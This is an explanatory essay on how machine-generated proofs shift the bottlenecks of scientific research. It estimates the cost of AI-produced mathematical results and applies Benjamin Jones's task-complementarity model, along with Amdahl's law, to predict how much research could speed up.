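# How cheap machine-generated proofs could shift the bottlenecks of scientific research

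## The stages of research and the claim that the bottleneck moves

Scientific research means answering new questions and putting the answers into a form that other people can use. For most of its history, the scarce and admired part was the answer itself, such as a proof, a theory or the design of a molecule. In mathematics, answers have become easy to produce. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts. Fifteen months later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts of machine-generated mathematics in one day. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, by the mathematician Calegari (2026), called the release a watershed for the subject. If proposed answers take almost no effort to produce, something else must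 limit how fast research goes, and people who study this disagree about what.

Research can be divided into five stages. *Problem choice* means deciding which questions are worth working on, and it includes framing definitions and conjectures (statements that people suspect are true but cannot yet prove). The next stage is producing a *candidate result*, a proposed proof, theory, design or algorithm that nobody has yet checked or used. *Verification* establishes that the candidate is correct. *Integration* means understanding a correct result, connecting it to existing knowledge and making it usable by others. The empirical sciences also have to test the candidate against the physical world, by experiment or observation.

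Research can also be divided into stages in other ways. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), a Fields Medalist at UCLA, splits the solving of a mathematical problem into proof generation, verification, exposition, publication and "canonicalization", the slow process by which a result gets its best proof and a place in the textbooks. These stages start from an existing open problem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that they miss an earlier step. Its example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, a founding work of computer science. Turing's decisive step was to notice that a clerk who mechanically follows a rulebook could become a mathematical object, and checking or publishing proofs cannot supply that kind of insight. The objection is fair, so problem choice needs its own stage.

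### One theorem and one drug

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, and someone once asked whether they run out. Picking that question was the problem choice stage. It was a good choice because the question takes one line to state and its answer bears on much else about whole numbers.

Euclid gave the candidate result around 300 BC. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. The new number must then either be a prime missing from the list or be divisible by one. No finite list can therefore contain every prime, so there are infinitely many primes.

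Verification means going through those steps and looking for a gap. A well-known mistake is to assume that the new number is always prime. It is prime in some small cases, such as 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Euclid's argument still holds, since neither 59 nor 509 is on the list. A version of the proof that relied on the new number being prime would be wrong, although its conclusion would still be true.

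Integration took much longer. Mathematicians have since found at least 200 further proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In 1737 Leonhard Euler showed that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ..., taken over all the primes, grows without limit. This is a stronger result, because a finite list of primes would give a finite sum. Carl Friedrich Gauss later computed roughly the first 100,000 primes and saw that they become rarer, from about one number in seven near a thousand to about one in fourteen near a million. He could not prove the pattern. Tao described the episode in *Terence Tao*, a long March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and credited Gauss's conjecture with starting the field of analytic number theory. Work on an old result had produced a new problem, which then had to go through the same stages.

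A drug goes through the same stages and then has to work in people. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that uses generative AI, chose the problem of treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs without a known cause. Its candidate is rentosertib, an oral drug that blocks a protein called TNIK. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes the drug as AI-designed. Verification happens in the laboratory, where chemists establish that a molecule blocks the intended protein and toxicologists look for harm in cells and animals.

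Clinical trials test whether patients get better, which none of this earlier work shows. They usually have three phases: a small group to look for harm, a larger one to find the dose and early signs of benefit, and a Phase III trial big enough to settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced that last phase on 7 July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose to a patient two months later. The company calls it the first Phase III trial of a drug that came out of generative AI. The last stage for a drug is integration, meaning approval, manufacture and prescription by doctors, and rentosertib may never reach it. Designing another molecule on a computer doesn't shorten how long doctors must monitor the lungs of patients in the trial.

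### What a proof is, and why mathematics came first

Ideally, every statement in a proof is either an axiom (an agreed starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by an agreed rule of logic. In practice, mathematicians write prose and leave out whatever they expect an expert to fill in. OpenAI notes in a profile of Tao that most working mathematics is still written this informally. Accepting such a proof therefore depends partly on trusting the author's care and the patience of the colleagues who read it.

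A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language so that a computer program can check it. The most widely used language and program for research mathematics is Lean, whose checking relies on a small core of trusted code. In Tao's words, the correctness of such a proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". Formal proofs first became useful for arguments too complex for any one person to verify. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives two examples, the proofs of the four color theorem (four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ) and the Kepler conjecture (no packing of equal balls is denser than the pile on a fruit stall).

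Formal proof also changes how people can divide the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that a group can break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence in every piece. However, formal proof does not make an argument easier to understand, and a reader can accept that thousands of lines of Lean are correct without understanding why the theorem holds.

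Tao's lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026) give three reasons why AI succeeded in mathematics before other fields. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, even when they disagree about which theorems are interesting. Proofs can be produced and checked entirely digitally, without samples, instruments or experiments. Finally, a very large part of the literature that a solver needs is already online. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, describes the laboratory as a whiteboard and a laptop, and notes that a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds.

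Quick checking helps in training AI systems as well as in using them. In reinforcement learning, as Avigad (2026) describes it in *The Future of Mathematics*, a system strings together conventional moves and learns from a record of which attempts succeeded which moves look promising in a given position. This requires a fast, inexpensive and reliable way to tell success from failure, which mathematics has. A drug trial is far too slow and expensive to serve this purpose, and nobody has a dependable automatic score for whether a question was worth asking. Tao finds AI much weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data. Easy machine-generated proofs are therefore poor evidence that the other stages will become easy in the same way or at the same time.

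### Bottlenecks, elasticity, complements and substitutes

In economics, a *bottleneck* is the input or stage whose scarcity limits the output of the whole process. If a bakery's bakers can shape 90 loaves an hour but its oven can bake only 60, the bakery produces 60 loaves an hour. Doubling the number of bakers would not change that. Doubling the oven's capacity would raise output only to 90, because the bottleneck would move from the oven to the bakers.

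*Elasticity* is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With the 60-loaf oven, one percent more oven space gives one percent more bread, so the elasticity of bread output with respect to oven space is 1. It is 0 for bakers, because adding more of them gives no extra bread. In real workplaces, elasticities are mostly between 0 and 1. For example, if spare bakers can load the oven a little faster, and one percent more bakers gives 0.3 percent more bread, the elasticity is 0.3.

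Two inputs are *complements* if more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, as with bakers and ovens. They are *substitutes* if one can do the other's job, as with gas and electric ovens. Most pairs of inputs are partly both, and technology can change the mix. When a human referee must read every proposed proof, candidate proofs and referees are complements, so more candidates only lengthen the queue. When the model supplies a formal proof along with the prose, machine work replaces some of the referee's work. In rentosertib's trial, molecules and patients are close to pure complements, because extra molecules cannot replace patients.

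Economists who model whole fields or economies use an *idea production function*, a formula in which the rate of progress depends on existing knowledge and on *research effort*, the combined quantity of researchers, machines and computing power at work. Existing knowledge can speed progress by supplying tools for the next result, but it can also slow progress because researchers have already answered the easier questions. Much of the disagreement over AI and science is about whether the formula should treat machine effort as a substitute for everything people do in research or as a complement to some part of it that stays scarce.

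### Tao's claim

The best-known statement that the bottleneck has moved is Tao's, from the March 2026 interview. Patel had suggested that the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked rather like a language model, trying one relationship after another until something fitted. Kepler's favorite early theory, which nested the orbits of the six known planets around the five regular solids, was beautiful but off by about 10 percent. He could discover the error, and later arrive at the true elliptical orbits, only because Tycho Brahe had spent decades recording the planets' positions ten times more precisely than anyone before. Tao replied that Brahe deserves celebrating too. He said AI "has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication, but that this does not create abundance by itself and "now the bottleneck is different." People can generate thousands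 of theories for a single scientific problem, which somebody then has to evaluate. Scientists can argue over one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do that for a thousand papers a day.

The headline of The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* names only verification as the new bottleneck. Tao also listed validation and working out which ideas advance a subject and which are dead ends. Another of his stories shows that these are different tasks. Johann Bode fitted a simple formula to the distances of the planets, and when astronomers discovered Uranus, and then Ceres in the asteroid belt, both were where the formula predicted. Neptune, discovered later, was far from its predicted place. Bode's arithmetic was correct, and only the discovery of another planet could show that the pattern was a coincidence. It is also possible to reject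 a good theory by mistake. Copernicus's Sun-centered system at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, so a referee who judged theories on accuracy alone would have rejected the better one.

The date of the claim also matters. In March, most machine-generated candidate proofs in mathematics were wrong. Tao put the success rate at 1 or 2 percent for any given problem on the list of some 1,100 that Paul Erdős left behind, or 50 to 100 attempts for each solution. At that rate, sorting correct proofs from wrong ones is bound to be the main task. Calegari's criticism of OpenAI's October papers puts more emphasis on failures of integration. He says some of the papers are wrong, but he also calls them atrociously written and faults them for not crediting earlier work. Tao had widened the claim by August. In his congress lecture, he expects a backlog at every step: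 proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs will wait for a readable account, and published proofs will be too numerous for the field to absorb.

Others place the bottleneck elsewhere. *Turing Agent* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing formal proofs, places it at verification. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Braverman (2026) argues that the central work is now deciding which questions are worth talking about, since machines can clear technical barriers on demand. Avigad worries more about understanding, which people used to gain by solving problems and no longer do when AI solves them. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt doubted that the hard part had become easy at all. He said that models help find a lemma in a paper, which is a long way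 from having a good idea. The AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Braverman mentions, makes Litt's view hard to maintain about finding proofs, though it may still be true of finding questions.

Even if we knew for certain which stage would limit research next, we would not know how fast research as a whole could go. If shaping loaves took no time, the bakery with the 60-loaf oven would sell no more bread than before, but with a 300-loaf oven its sales would rise from 90 loaves an hour to 300. The gain depends on how much spare capacity the other stages have and how far one input can replace another. Both have to be measured, and they differ from field to field. In AI research, a better model developed one year can contribute to the next year's research, so each advance might speed up the next unless something the models cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments,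 holds progress back.

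## What a machine-generated proof costs

People who say mathematics faces a new bottleneck assume that candidate results cost almost nothing to produce. The best evidence on their cost comes from two OpenAI releases, one of ten results in August 2026 and one of several hundred in October. For each release, OpenAI gave a figure for the computing used for the successful proofs. Neither figure includes failed attempts, which probably cost more in total than the successful ones.

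### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. They included new limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, and a proof that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points, which some new cryptography relies on) is hard to solve even approximately. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Astra was not yet on sale, so OpenAI used the token rates for Sol, another of its models, to estimate the cost at roughly $2,000.

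Readers disagreed about what the $2,000 covered. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, took it as the price of each result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, took it as the price of the whole set. OpenAI's announcement supports Mowshowitz. It gives the figure for "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which makes about $200 per result. The page has changed since August and no longer includes the claim, quoted by Scientific American from the original release, that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. But its sentence about cost matches the one Mowshowitz copied into his commentary.

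The $2,000 covered only finding the solutions. It did not cover preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the same model, or formalizing each argument in Lean, which the model did afterwards. It also excludes problems that Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on any of them.

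The number of other problems OpenAI tried is uncertain. *OpenAI, updated*, a blog post by Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026), repeats a rumor that the team tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2 percent. Calegari did not know how reliable the source was. At $200 per attempt, the ten solutions would have cost $100,000 in total, or $10,000 each. OpenAI also called the ten "a selection", so the number of successes may have been higher.

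A competitor's rerun gives an idea of what proofs cost when failed attempts are left out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to the company's Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within 24 hours, so other models could do some of this work too. But Alpöge already knew that a model had solved all ten, so he did not have to spend anything on finding out which problems were within reach.

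### 372 results from 4,000 problems

The October release is better documented. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes as 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems (about 234) and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent (about 100). The remaining 38 or so results fall short of either. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, and the rest are general proofs.

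Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of OpenAI's new math results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the share at "almost all". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

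Leech and colleagues estimate that the three hours correspond to 1 to 20 million tokens, and very roughly $100 to $1,000. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. At that rate, 1 to 20 million tokens would cost a similar amount, $50 to $1,000. Damon Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) separately estimates the cost of nine AI solutions for which he could find data, based on the number of arithmetic operations the computers performed. The average is $110. At the same cost per operation, the cheapest solution cost about $7 and the most expensive about $330.

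One of October's most celebrated results, a proof about the zeta function by OpenAI's model, doesn't belong in an estimate of what an ordinary proof costs. The function's zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis they are all on the center line. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing sliver. OpenAI noted that this 199-page proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

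### The cost of a success

If 372 of 4,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 9.3 percent, or one success per 10.8 attempts on average. The average cost of a success, including the failed attempts, is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At an estimated $100 to $1,000 per attempt, each result costs roughly $1,100 to $11,000, and the whole project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. If only the 234 full solutions count as successes, each one takes about 17 attempts and costs $1,700 to $17,000.

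This calculation assumes that failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, but OpenAI's three-hour average is only for results. Failures would cost more if the model kept going until it ran out of budget, and less if it gave up early on hopeless problems. There were 9.75 failures for every success, so the estimate depends heavily on the cost of a failure.

| Cost of a failed attempt, relative to a successful one | Cost per result if a success costs $100 | Cost per result if a success costs $1,000 |
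|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $300 | $3,000 |
| The same | $1,100 | $11,000 |
| Three times | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The calculation also assumes one attempt per problem. If OpenAI ran the model several times on problems it failed to solve at first, it made more than 4,000 attempts and each success cost more. Errors in the proofs matter less. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, and subtracting them from the total would barely change the estimate.

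The success rate depends on the list of problems as well as on the model. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9.3 percent with the 45 percent that OpenAI had announced earlier. At 45 percent, a success takes only 2.2 attempts on average. Binder found little sign that the rate falls as problems become more important. He ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, and counted how many had been solved since May 2026. AI helped solve about a third of those ranked from 31 to 100, and about a third of those ranked from 101 to 300. But AI companies may have tried harder on the famous problems, so these may still cost more to solve than obscure ones.

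The average cost over a list of problems is also a poor guide to the cost of proving a particular theorem. Someone who needs one specific conjecture settled might get a proof on the first attempt for $100, or might pay for 50 attempts and get nothing, because repeated attempts are likely to fail for the same reason. The estimate of $1,100 to $11,000 is useful only to someone who doesn't mind which tenth of the list gets solved.

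### Navier–Stokes, the expensive case

In September 2026, a month before the large release, OpenAI had spent far more on a single proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the project and reached the answer after 88 hours. Formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

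According to OpenAI's figures, which Willison quotes, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, including every Millennium Prize problem still open. About 130 billion of those tokens went into resolving Navier–Stokes, and they would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Binder, again working from arithmetic operations, estimates $2.7 million, about 25,000 times his average for an ordinary solution. Both figures exceed the $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

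These numbers are a rare direct measurement of how many tokens go to trying other problems. For every token the agents used on Navier–Stokes, they used about 1.3 on the rest of the list. If Navier–Stokes was the only success, the whole list took 2.3 times as many tokens as the successful attempt. That is well below October's multiple of 10.8, but only because the list was short.

### Costs outside the token price

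Training is the largest cost not included in the token price, and people disagree about whether it should count. Mowshowitz thinks the price of Astra's proofs should include part of Astra's development cost. Binder leaves training out. He argues that AI companies spend billions of dollars on a training run because the models are useful for coding and other paid work, and that their mathematical ability is largely a side effect.

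Binder is right about the cost of one more proof now that the models exist. Over the longer run Mowshowitz has a point, because someone must pay for the next model. If we charged 1 percent of a $1 billion training run to the 372 October results, that would add about $27,000 to the cost of each, several times the middle of the range for tokens and failures together. The amount per proof would shrink as the model produced more proofs.

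Formalizing a proof can cost more than finding it. Binder reports an average cost of $940 to write a solution in Lean, based on 49 problems with usable data, compared with $110 to solve a problem. The two averages come from different sets of problems, so their ratio is approximate. The range is wide, from about $10 to about $8,000 at his cost per operation. Leech and colleagues put the share of October's results with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent, so formalizing the rest would add to their cost.

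The cost of people's time is harder to estimate. OpenAI has not said how many hours its staff spent preparing the August manuscripts. Later in October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of three new results. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results by AI. The outside experts' time is part of the cost of integration, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that cost.

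### Comparison with a mathematician's month

Binder estimates that a typical mathematics paper takes about 0.37 years (4.4 months) of full-time research, and uses this as a rough lower bound on the human effort needed to solve one of these problems. If a mathematician costs a university $10,000 a month in salary and overheads, the paper costs about $44,000. An October result costs $1,100 to $11,000 and a Lean proof adds $940, for a total of about $2,000 to $12,000. The university pays about the same for one to five weeks of the mathematician's time.

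The comparison understates the human cost, because the machine's price includes failed attempts and the human price doesn't. Many mathematicians spend years on a problem without solving it. Even successful proofs can take much longer than 4.4 months. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which would cost $840,000 at the same rate. The computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of the questions that Astra settled in August, about how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of quantum game falls when the players repeat it. He proved a weaker version in 2016 and left the stronger one open.

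The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, was not cheap. Binder's $2.7 million would pay for more than 22 years of a mathematician's time, though hiring people could not have produced the proof in four days. The statistician Nate Silver asked what the same money would have achieved if the companies had spent it on human mathematicians. Mowshowitz guessed that it wouldn't have done much in the short term, since there are few good mathematicians, they already work hard, and training more takes many years. Computing power is much easier to buy quickly. At $1,000 each, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, $4 million could pay for 4,000 attempts. The same money would employ 33 mathematicians for a year, if that many were available.

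### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous proof of 2026 adds almost nothing to what we know about cost. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that he did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing he had used. Without that number, the claim in the blog's title is only a plausible guess. The human contribution was also larger than in the October release. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length, including Alpöge's description of steering the work toward the right setting before Claude pulled ahead. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so an expert was involved for up to six weeks.

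The proof's length gives a crude lower bound on its cost. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts it at 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. If a line takes about 15 tokens, the finished text alone is about 255 million tokens, which would cost about $13,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. That is more than the high estimate for an entire October result, and it excludes the search for the argument, the discarded drafts and Alpöge's time.

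## How much research speeds up when one input becomes free

Proving is only part of a mathematician's work, so when the price of proofs collapses, mathematics speeds up by much less than the price falls. The speedup depends mainly on the share of research spending that used to go on proving, and on how far plentiful proofs can make up for a shortage of other research inputs. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has built a model that estimates the speedup from these two quantities. He finds that even infinitely capable machines add little if they do only a minority of the tasks.

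### When every project needs the same mix of work

Suppose, for illustration, that a mathematics institute spends $100,000 on each project. Finding the proof takes $40,000, and the other $60,000 pays for other work, such as choosing the problem, checking the proof and writing it up. Suppose also that every project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. If finding proofs becomes free, a project costs $60,000. A budget of $3 million then pays for 50 projects instead of 30, so the institute does 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as much research. Further improvements in finding proofs can't raise that number, because the institute already pays nothing for this step.

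Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. If a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 40 of them sorting data, making the sorting instant leaves 60 seconds of other work, so the program runs 1.67 times as fast. More generally, if one part takes a share s of the running time and becomes λ times as fast, the whole program becomes 1/(1 − s + s/λ) times as fast.

The formula also shows that the gains diminish quickly. With s at 0.4, making proofs ten times cheaper speeds up research by a factor of 1.56, and making them free raises that only to 1.67. An October result with a Lean proof costs roughly 4 to 20 times less than a typical mathematician's paper, so a tenfold saving is a reasonable guess for mathematics today. If the fixed recipe described research accurately, most of the benefit of cheap proofs would already be available.

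### Benjamin Jones's model

A fixed recipe is an extreme assumption. An institute with unlimited proofs may be able to economize on something else. For example, it can choose its problems less carefully, since attacking a bad one costs nothing. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this kind of replacement. He divides research into many tasks and assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to an average of the amounts of each task that researchers get done:

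progress ∝ [mean of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount done of one task, and θ (theta) determines the type of average. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, so a surplus in one task fully offsets a shortfall in another. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals), which small values pull down strongly. As θ falls toward minus infinity, the average approaches the smallest value, as in the fixed recipe. Jones assumes θ is below 0, which makes the tasks complements, and a lower θ means tighter bottlenecks.

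In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) imagined that researchers looking for cancer drugs have a productivity of 1 at every task, and that AI makes them infinitely productive at half of the tasks. The ordinary mean of 1 and infinity is infinite, but the harmonic mean is 2.

In the model, people can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. The laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. When machines improve, it spends a smaller share of the budget on their tasks and moves the savings to the tasks that now limit progress.

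The solution needs only the machines' share of spending before the improvement, s, and a number b that depends on θ through b = θ/(θ − 1). If machines become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s + s × λ^(−b))^(−1/b)

As λ grows without limit, this approaches (1 − s)^(−1/b). With the fixed recipe, b is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the limit is 1/(1 − s)².

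The same algebra applies to any group of tasks that becomes cheaper, so it also covers the institute whose proofs become free. At θ = −1 its research speeds up by at most 0.6^(−2) = 2.78 times, compared with 1.67 times under the fixed recipe. The higher figure is the product of two gains, each a factor of 1.67. First, the institute can spend its whole budget on the other work, and so do 1.67 times as much of it. Second, proofs can partly replace the other work, so unlimited proofs would raise the harmonic mean by a factor of 1.67 even if the amount of other work stayed the same. The second gain disappears under the fixed recipe, because extra proofs are useless without more of the other work.

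This also explains why Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, although his formula reproduces it only when θ goes to minus infinity. A computer's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, weighted by how much work each part does. The laboratory in Jones's model can also shift its budget between tasks, which adds a second gain. Without that shift, the limit at θ = −1 would be 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law.

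The table gives the speed-up for the institute that spends 40 percent of its budget on proving.

| Fall in the cost of a proof | Fixed recipe | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| 100 times cheaper | 1.66 | 2.44 | 3.10 |
| Free | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.63 |

The three columns are fairly close at a tenfold saving but diverge as proofs become free. Disagreement about θ therefore matters less for mathematics today than for forecasts about extremely capable machines.

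### Better machines or more tasks

Jones applies the model to research in general. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so he sets s to one third. With this s and θ = −1, infinite productivity in everything except the human work would make progress 2.25 times as fast.

Even this overstates AI's effect, because the non-wage third also pays for buildings, chemicals, electricity and telescopes, which a better model doesn't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely capable AI makes progress 1.44 times as fast. The gains are much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress would be up to 4 times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, up to 225 times.

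All four results follow from the rule that, at θ = −1, the greatest possible gain is 1 divided by the square of the share of the original budget spent on tasks that are still not free. The last column shows the gain from the same changes under the fixed recipe, which is 1 divided by the share itself.

| Tasks that become free | Original budget share of the rest | Gain at θ = −1 | Gain with a fixed recipe |
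|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He asks what it would take to make progress ten times faster, his threshold for "transformative" AI. At θ = −1, no level of ability would be enough unless AI took over about half of the human tasks. If AI took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive, and at 80 percent about 10 times would be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a brilliant AI working much faster than people. On Jones's numbers, they would not make research ten times faster if more than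 half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

Automating more tasks can speed up research even if the machines don't improve. Suppose machines do half of the tasks for a third of the budget. At θ = −1, this implies that they are four times as cost-effective as people. Using equally good machines for all the tasks would make progress 2.25 times as fast, the same gain as making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. But if machines were only as cost-effective as people, using them for every task would bring no gain.

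These figures describe the immediate jump in the rate of progress. The lasting effect is smaller if ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. The figures also vary by field. Jones says thinking makes up nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, so a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously there. He expects modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up more of the budget. Mathematics could therefore be near the bottom of the table or near the top, depending on whether AI can do the rest of a mathematician's work as well as the proving.

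### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The predicted speedup from very capable machines depends heavily on the estimate of θ. If machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1, 3.4 times as fast at θ = −1/2 and 7.6 times as fast at θ = −1/4. At θ = 0 the gain has no upper limit.

Jones's preferred value of −1 comes from a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how research output varied with the people who produced it. All the estimates were below 0, and the median was about −1. This means a typical team's output was close to the harmonic mean of its members' contributions, which gives more weight to the weaker ones.

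The study varied people, not machines, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. He considers the principle the same, but replacing a colleague with a better one is a much smaller change than making a task a thousand times cheaper, and nobody knows whether θ stays constant over that range. It might fall if researchers soon run out of uses for the abundant input, or rise if they find new ways of working that use more of it. People also aren't equivalent to tasks, since two colleagues on a paper often share the same tasks and can cover for each other. So −1 is not a measurement of AI's effect on research.

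Jones also gives historical examples in which one input improved enormously but overall progress was much slower. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. Telescopes and microscopes have vastly extended human sight, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but drug designers still have to do all the steps that come after the prediction. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while average productivity across the economy has roughly tripled.

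These examples are good evidence against values of θ near 1, where a huge improvement in one important task would have transformed everything, but they don't show whether θ is −1, −1/2 or −3. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure, and nobody knows how slowly it would have gone without computers. The list of tasks also changes. In a published discussion of Jones's paper, Bronwyn Hall examined particle physics, where computing radically improved some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new work for people.

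A simpler test is to ask whether a single failure ruins the result. If it does, θ can't be above 0. An exam grade is an ordinary mean, so a student who gets 98 percent of the answers right does very well. But a rocket with 98 percent of its parts working may explode, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

Jones suggests measuring AI's effect on research directly, using benchmarks that break real research into small tasks, such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces. Experimenters could vary how much AI and human effort goes into each piece and observe the effect on the finished replication.

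### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". Instead of θ, they use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input replaces another. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 1/2, and the fixed recipe corresponds to σ = 0.

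Their best-known example is infinite software. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If an input with a share s of GDP becomes infinitely abundant, in their model GDP grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). With s at 2 percent, GDP rises by about 2 percent if σ is 1/2, but by only 0.9 percent at their preferred value of σ = 0.3. Charles Jones used the 2 percent figure in slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

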